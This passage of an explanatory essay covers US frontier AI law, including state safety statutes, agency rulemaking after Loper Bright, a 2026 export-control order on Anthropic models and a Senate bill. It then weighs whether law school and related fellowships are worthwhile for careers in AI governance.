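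The final bill let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure. SB 53 is more rigid, because the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year but the legislature has to enact them. A number written into a statute can go out of date quickly. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration raised the limit repeatedly, and theoretical operations per second eventually became useless as a measure.

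In his veto message, Newsom made a more basic objection to SB 1047, which was that it selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. This is a fair criticism of any computing threshold, because computing power is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for its risks. The threshold's advantage is that a company can work out before training whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. SB 53 kept the threshold but required much less of the companies above it, and that was enough for Newsom to sign.

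### Audits in Illinois

Illinois copied most of California's approach, including the $500 million revenue test (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Unlike California and New York, it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

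New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditors check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer can pass easily by promising little and takes a legal risk by promising a lot. To fix this, a drafter would have to write minimum contents for the framework into the law or give an agency the power to set them. The second option raises the question of what agencies may do.

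### How agencies make rules

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to decide how much computing power makes a model "frontier". The department's lawyers would first draft a proposed rule and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Anyone could then comment. A developer might write that computing power used for tuning shouldn't count, and the department would have to answer that objection when it published the final rule. This procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. LawAI's researchers estimate that it takes from several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months.

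An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", and Congress can waive the requirement or set a deadline. A waiver can leave an agency unaware that its definition doesn't work, because agencies often learn this from comments.

The developer could then sue. Courts ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible reason for its choice. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that the seatbelts might not work, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. If the Commerce Department set the threshold at 10^26 without explaining why it had rejected 10^25, a developer could challenge the decision on the same ground. The department's lawyers therefore spend much of their time building a written record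 that a judge will accept.

### Loper Bright and old statutes

The developer could also argue that the statute never gave the agency the power it used. For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

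LawAI's researchers illustrate the change with a dispute over electric motors. A 1970s energy law let the Department of Energy set standards for a "small electric motor". In 2010 the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Today a court would probably choose whichever definition fitted the statute better, and the department could lose.

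Before the Supreme Court overturned Chevron, Bullock (2024) predicted in a LawAI post, *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, that the change would dramatically affect agencies' ability to regulate in several fields. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a subject on which judges would now have the last word. LawAI's later paper on definitions finds her warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. Stanford Law School's *Lessons from the End of Chevron* also stresses that the Court kept parts of the old system that had let agencies win. The practical lesson for drafters is to write the delegation into the statute. If a federal law covered models "as capable as" a 2024 model and didn't say who updates the threshold, every update could end up in court.

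*Loper Bright* matters most where Congress has not passed an AI law and an agency has to rely on an old one. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024), LawAI concluded that the government could not track and license advanced chips and models without new legislation. But some existing statutes could do part of the job. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and President Biden used it to require reports on AI safety tests. That broad wording should hold up fairly well after *Loper Bright*, though officials had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of industries.

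The same Act could help the labs with their antitrust problem, because it gives companies a defence to antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. LawAI thought these could include an agreement on the pace of training larger models.

A law that tells the Department of Health and Human Services to keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins away from terrorists is a much weaker basis. In theory, the department could read it as a power to license AI models that help people make these pathogens and toxins. LawAI expected courts to reject that reading even before taking *Loper Bright* into account. The "major questions" doctrine is another obstacle because it requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation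 Gauntlet* that the Court's decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download.

### The export-control order of June 2026

LawAI ranked export controls, which limit sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people, among the most promising existing powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them on Anthropic, in a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

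The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 about sales to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) assumed that the Anthropic letter relied on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Reuters then saw a copy, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carried the Reuters report that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models. This fits a different rule, on military-intelligence uses. Four members of Congress asked about that rule in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026),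 a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

It is doubtful whether that rule covers an online chatbot. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the model's weights as the easiest thing to control, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. A lawyer for Anthropic would have asked why the House needed that bill if the department already had the power. The government's best answer was probably that a model's replies could be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

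Anthropic had few of the usual procedural arguments. The U.S. Code exempts most work under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The department therefore needed no comment period, and Anthropic could not bring the ordinary claim that the decision was badly reasoned. *Loper Bright* is also harder to use, because it rested on one of those sections. A company can still argue that an order breaks the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but those claims are harder to win. The usual reason for the exemption is speed, since exporters given months of notice could ship everything before a ban began. That reason makes more sense for chips going to a foreign army than for an order that shut off a product used throughout the United States.

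The members of Congress also asked whether the department had skipped a separate process for controlling emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the letter needed none. No court ruled on the question. The department withdrew the controls after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

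### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt to do so.

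*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in *Lawfare*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because every other developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. Asked what would make the next lab cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Conner works for a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation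 for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the technology industry, reached much the same conclusion in June.

The description is accurate but leaves out that an ordinary licensing system would give developers more protection. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The administration has kept its framework secret, so a lawyer advising a developer has to guess the criteria from two cases. If the government asks the company to wait, the lawyer has no formal decision to challenge.

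### The Senate draft and preemption

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would give the government statutory power to stop the release of an AI model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

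The right to sue would be a large improvement on the June letter, but its value would depend on the bill's wording. If the bill required judges to accept any finding of danger that had some evidence behind it, few companies would win. If judges had to weigh the evidence from scratch, a dangerous model might reach the public during the case unless the bill kept the block in place.

The draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws. A clause that preempted all state law "relating to" AI safety could remove SB 53, the Illinois audits and perhaps an injured person's right to sue in tort. A narrower clause could preempt only state rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, and a savings clause could protect tort claims. Congress would also have to decide when preemption would begin. If it began when the president signed the bill, developers might face neither state nor federal rules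 for the year or more an agency needed to write its own. Delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect would avoid this gap.

### Jobs in legislatures and agencies

Legislative staff have the earliest influence on a bill. A member's policy staff do not need a law degree or a bar licence. Committee counsel usually have a law degree, though requirements vary by committee. Congress can generally pay only citizens and some noncitizens, such as permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. State legislatures usually require only the right to work in the United States. State staff may also get more responsibility for AI sooner, since states passed the existing frontier AI laws.

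Drafting offices hire lawyers. California requires its deputy legislative counsel to belong to the state bar, and Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, recruits mostly solicitors and barristers. The work suits people who like precise language and don't mind drafting bills they disagree with. Someone who wants to push for a particular AI policy would be better off on a legislator's staff or at a group that sponsors bills.

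Licensing officers and policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security do not need a law degree. The lawyers who advise the bureau work for the Commerce Department's general counsel and need a licence from any American state. In practice, both kinds of job require citizenship, and many of them require a security clearance. The bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so it may soon have more of these jobs.

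The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, hires lawyers alongside technical specialists. Its legal posts usually require a law degree but no licence to practise. Candidates must normally be EU citizens and know two official EU languages, which rules out most American and British applicants.

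## Whether lawyers are scarce and whether law school is worth it

The case for a shortage of lawyers in AI governance depends on three claims: that the success of AI policy depends on legal detail, that non-lawyers can't quickly learn what lawyers know, and that there are more useful posts than suitable people to fill them. The evidence supports the claim about legal detail fairly well and the claim about unfilled posts poorly.

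### How much depends on legal detail

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that putting ideas into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than having them. That work includes "drafting language that holds up" and handling disputes between agencies. It gives the example of the opioid epidemic, on which Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Those laws mostly dealt with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl.

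The opioid laws are a weak example of the need for lawyers, because a public health expert was more likely than a lawyer to anticipate fentanyl. AI bills are better examples. Whether SB 53 covers some models depends on the words "any subsequent fine-tuning", and a missing savings clause could leave injured people without the right to sue. But good drafting matters most once a bill has enough votes and somebody is willing to enforce it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he disliked its approach, and Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving an order with a doubtful legal basis.

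### What legal training adds

Only lawyers can represent clients in court and give them legal advice, but most policy research, legislative work and advocacy needs no licence. 80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* says people can learn enough law to research these subjects without a degree, though law school would probably make them much better at it. The guide also cites a 2017 survey in which about 16 percent of congressional staff in Washington had law degrees and about 30 percent had a master's degree.

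Seeing where a policy will fail is harder to learn than what the policy requires. An engineer can learn in an afternoon that SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but may not know to ask who has the power to update that threshold, or what a court will do if the statute doesn't specify.

According to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*, applicants to its US and EU tracks generally need formal legal training because the work requires a strong grasp of existing law. The more exploratory Legal Frontiers track is also open to computer scientists, economists and historians. A policy team therefore needs at least one good lawyer, but most of its members can do without a law degree.

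### Applicants and posts

LawAI thought that rigorous legal research on AI was missing, but this may be because nobody was paying for the work rather than because researchers are scarce. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, O'Keefe (2020) described a "managerial bottleneck" in AI policy, where far more people wanted to enter the field than it had supervisors for. He called the field frustrating to enter and said he had been very lucky.

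The few available numbers are consistent with his view. The Legal Priorities Project once received 864 applications for a summer fellowship, 122 of them from the United States, even though it advertised the fellowship after most American law students had made their summer plans. LawAI still gets too many applications to give individual feedback. The 80,000 Hours law school guide also says that many more people want the most influential legal jobs than can get them, so employers often filter candidates by the school they attended.

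Most of those 864 applicants may have been unsuitable, so a shortage of good candidates is still possible. But nobody seems to have published figures on how many vacancies there are in AI law or how long they stay open, so claims of a shortage rest on little data.

If O'Keefe's description still holds, the field mainly lacks experienced people. An administrative lawyer who leaves a firm after ten years can supervise others fairly soon, while a new graduate needs one of the few supervised positions. LawAI pays $5,000 for referring a successful candidate to some permanent posts, which suggests that it has to search for staff, though a well-funded employer might offer this anyway. State governments may be less crowded, since 80,000 Hours considers their AI policy jobs less competitive than federal ones.

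Commercial demand for lawyers is weak evidence of whether they are scarce in AI governance. AI companies hired 46 lawyers from the 200 largest American firms in the first half of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026), but the leading recruiter was Harvey, which sells AI tools for legal work.

### AI's effect on legal work

A student who starts law school in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2030. AI can already do much of the research and first drafting that junior lawyers used to do, and will probably do more by then. A legislative aide with no legal training can ask a model whether a bill conflicts with existing law and get a useful memo in minutes. This weakens the claim that other people can't quickly acquire a lawyer's skills.

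The aide still has to notice when the memo is wrong. The Law Gazette reports that material invented by AI systems keeps appearing in court, and that a British judge admonished Pinsent Masons, a large firm with long experience of legal AI, over inaccurate AI-generated evidence. Such errors may become rare, but courts and clients will probably still want a person to take responsibility. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that bottlenecks elsewhere in the legal system will by default stop advanced AI from making legal outcomes cheaper. For example, writing briefs faster doesn't shorten the wait for a judge.

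So far, American hiring figures show little sign that AI is hurting law graduates' job prospects. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, down 7.5 percent, and links this to AI. But the class shrank by 7.0 percent, according to FindLaw, and those firms hired 18.2 percent of it, compared with about 18.3 percent of the previous class. A record 84.6 percent of graduates found jobs that required or anticipated a bar licence.

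Politics did more harm than AI to the jobs that matter most for governance. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) reports that federal agencies hired about 690 graduates from the class of 2025, down 37 percent from nearly 1,100 the year before. Some students lost offers because of President Trump's hiring freeze, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Graduate Employment Hits Record High Again in 2025, ABA Data Shows*.

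Signs of AI's effect are clearer in other countries. MinterEllison became the first major Australian firm to say that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). In Britain, vacancies for paralegals, who do routine legal work without being qualified lawyers, have fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023, while the number of solicitors has grown (The Global Recruiter, *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring*, 2026). If employers cut junior work first, the field will have even fewer experienced lawyers to recruit in ten years.

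### Jobs that require a law degree

| Work | Is a JD necessary? | What else helps or can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation, legal advice to agencies, in-house counsel | Yes, with a bar licence | A few states accept an apprenticeship with a lawyer or judge |
| Teaching law at a university | Generally | Publications |
| Think tank research | No | A PhD or master's degree |
| Congressional policy staff | No | A master's degree, campaign work or earlier staff jobs |
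| Policy posts in federal agencies | No | A master's degree, a PhD or technical experience |
| Policy research at an AI company | No | Technical knowledge and a specialism |

The entry on AI companies relies on O'Keefe's report of a statement by Jack Clark, then his manager at OpenAI. Clark said the policy team considered technical familiarity essential and was equally happy to hire people with no degree or with a PhD. That was in 2020, and larger companies may now be stricter.

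### Arguments for and against law school

80,000 Hours rates law school "sometimes recommended". Its guide says a law degree is required for some jobs and gives candidates an advantage in others, especially senior government posts. Students also learn how courts and agencies work and meet people who may later hold influential positions, and they can try out employers such as the Department of Justice through internships.

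The guide's main objections to law school are the cost, the stress and the risk of drifting into corporate law. First-year students often spend 50 to 60 hours a week on their courses, and burnout is fairly common. Many of their classmates want jobs at large firms, and loan payments make those salaries hard to refuse. The guide reports anecdotally that many people who planned to work in policy end up practising law. Among 2021 graduates, 76 percent took jobs that required a bar licence, compared with 96 percent at Columbia, but most had probably wanted to practise from the start.

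As a rule of thumb, O'Keefe thinks a place at Harvard, Yale or Stanford is very likely worth taking, and one at Columbia, Chicago or New York University probably is. He suggests that applicants seriously consider the rest of the top 14 but be wary of lower-ranked schools. The 80,000 Hours guide gives a similar warning, because many of these schools charge almost as much as the top ones and their graduates get much worse jobs.

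One reader, Linch, objected that an applicant who gets into a good school but not a top one may also have weaker options outside law. The objection is fair because applicants should compare a school with their own next-best option, which they can't learn from the ranking. Rank also matters less when the person hiring isn't a lawyer, as often happens in Congress and at think tanks.

O'Keefe's advice covered many careers, and it is probably too favorable to law school for someone interested only in AI policy. People who can get into Harvard Law School can usually get other good jobs. O'Keefe himself thought that credentials were probably not enough without work showing that a candidate could handle the field's unusual problems. To do that work, he took a risk and spent his second summer of law school as a research intern in AI governance. Law students normally spend that summer at the firm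 that will later hire them, so the internship would have made it harder for him to join a large firm.

### What a JD costs

In 2021 many highly ranked private law schools charged nearly $70,000 a year, while some state universities charged their own residents less than $20,000. JD-Next, a law school admissions test, gives an average of $46,000, based on 2025 figures.

A recent graduate who could earn $78,000 a year, the base salary for junior fellows at Horizon, a programme that places people in government and think tanks, would give up $234,000 in salary during three years of law school. Tuition at the average price adds $138,000, for a total of $372,000. Two summers as a LawAI fellow, at $20,000 each, would reduce the total to $332,000. This leaves out tax, interest and pay rises, as well as living expenses, which the student would have either way. With the same summer earnings, the total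 would be $404,000 if tuition were $70,000 a year. Even with a full scholarship it would be $194,000, because the lost salary is the larger part of the cost.

To recover $332,000 over ten years, the graduate would have to earn about $33,000 a year more than without the degree. A large firm would easily pay that much more. NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report* (2026) puts the median starting salary for new law graduates in private practice at $156,875. But the median for clerks to federal judges was $77,318, and a fellowship for new law graduates at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, paid $66,000, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Law & Policy Jobs Resource*. Both are less than the student could have earned without law school. Someone who stays in public interest work may never recover the money, so the jobs that require or favor a law degree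 have to be reason enough to get one.

Borrowing has also become harder. Before July 2026, law students could cover the full cost of attendance with federal loans. New borrowers can now borrow at most $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. JD-Next says the full cost, including living expenses, can easily exceed $220,000 over three years, or about $73,000 a year. At that cost, a student with no savings would need roughly $23,000 a year from scholarships, family or private lenders.

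Most top schools have programmes that help graduates in lower-paid public interest jobs repay their loans. Some of these programmes leave graduates with about $40,000 a year after tax and loan payments, and often forgive any remaining debt after ten years. Applicants should check whether a school's programme covers private loans, because the new federal loan limits will push more students towards them.

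A part-time degree avoids most of the lost salary. Georgetown and George Washington University both offer well-regarded programmes, typically four years of evening or weekend classes. A student who kept a $78,000 policy job in Washington would pay only the tuition, around $138,000 at the average price. The work would be exhausting, but the student would graduate with four years of experience.

### Other degrees and early jobs

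For people who want to make policy and don't need a licence, 80,000 Hours recommends seriously considering a master's degree in public policy. It usually takes two years and allows more choice of courses than a JD, although a JD may count for somewhat more in certain jobs. In the example above, studying for one year less saves $124,000 if tuition is the same. But federal loans for a policy master's are capped at $20,500 a year, a lower limit than for a law degree, so a student without savings may find the master's harder to finance. A PhD takes longer, but top universities usually pay for it.

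A job in a congressional office or a think tank pays from the start and lets people find out whether they like the work. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. Working first does little harm to a later law school application. In one recent class at Harvard Law School, 82 percent of students had been out of college for at least a year.

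80,000 Hours says that technical experience is often more useful than a general policy background. O'Keefe wished he knew more about machine learning and doubted that a policy researcher could know too much about it. An engineer who understands how developers test models would usually gain more from a year in a legislator's office than from three years of law school, unless they want to litigate, advise an agency as its lawyer or teach law.

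Most people who are unsure about law school should take a policy job first, and apply if they keep running into work that requires a law licence. Those who go should choose courses that prepare them for that work. O'Keefe found administrative, constitutional, national security, corporate and antitrust law useful, among other subjects.

### Fellowships and short courses

Fellowships address the lack of supervision directly, because they pay for a newcomer's time and usually provide a mentor.

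| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI, US summer | 10 weeks | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving to Washington | Law students, including those about to start, and people with comparable professional experience |
| LawAI, EU Law summer | About 10 weeks | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for moving to Cambridge | People who have studied or practised EU law |
| LawAI, Legal Frontiers summer | One summer, mostly remote | Depends on location: $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in Britain and the EU | Lawyers and people from other fields |
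| LawAI, academic | Two years, possibly three | $130,000 a year | People seeking jobs as American law professors |
| Horizon | Up to two years | $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year | People with relevant expertise; no particular degree |

Applications for LawAI's 2027 summer fellowships close on January 29. Former fellows have gone to the Commerce Department, leading AI companies, universities and think tanks, but LawAI doesn't say how many. The academic fellowship is new and has no placement record. It gives fellows time to write articles without having to teach, and LawAI promises them full control over their conclusions.

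Horizon pays more experienced fellows more, according to Opportunity Desk. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, an announcement for an earlier round, listed US citizens and green card holders as eligible. Horizon has placed fellows in the White House, the Commerce Department and Senate committees, according to Rutgers, and its network has more than 100 fellows and alumni. This is a better record than LawAI's, partly because the fellowship itself is a policy job. Neither record shows how much the programmes helped, since the people selected might have found good jobs anyway.

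Practising lawyers can start with shorter programmes. Horizon's Career Accelerator runs online from September to May and offers money and contacts to mid-career professionals moving into AI policy, among others (La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026)). LawAI's *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI* was a five-day gathering on EU law for students, professionals and academics. The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, a five-day course planned for Britain in September 2026, was meant to teach lawyers how models work and how developers test them, according to the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*. ERA's *Summer Course on AI, Digital and IT law in the EU* cost up to €990 and covered digital law more broadly, so it suits lawyers who advise ordinary companies better than those interested in frontier developers.

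### Britain and the EU

Most European lawyers study law as their first degree, so they don't have to choose, as Americans do, between three expensive years of law school and a salary. In England and Wales, graduates in other subjects can become solicitors by passing the Solicitors Qualifying Examination and completing two years of qualifying work experience. Paid paralegal work can count towards those two years, so the fall in paralegal vacancies may make this route harder. British student loans are less risky than American ones, because graduates repay a share of their income above a threshold.

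Each EU country licenses its own lawyers, but the AI Act applies in all of them, so someone who knows the Act well can do policy research anywhere in the EU without requalifying. Europeans who already have a law degree and want to work in the United States can take a one-year master's in law (LLM) instead of a JD. American citizenship rules would still keep them out of most federal jobs, so they should first check that the think tanks and companies they hope to join will sponsor a visa.
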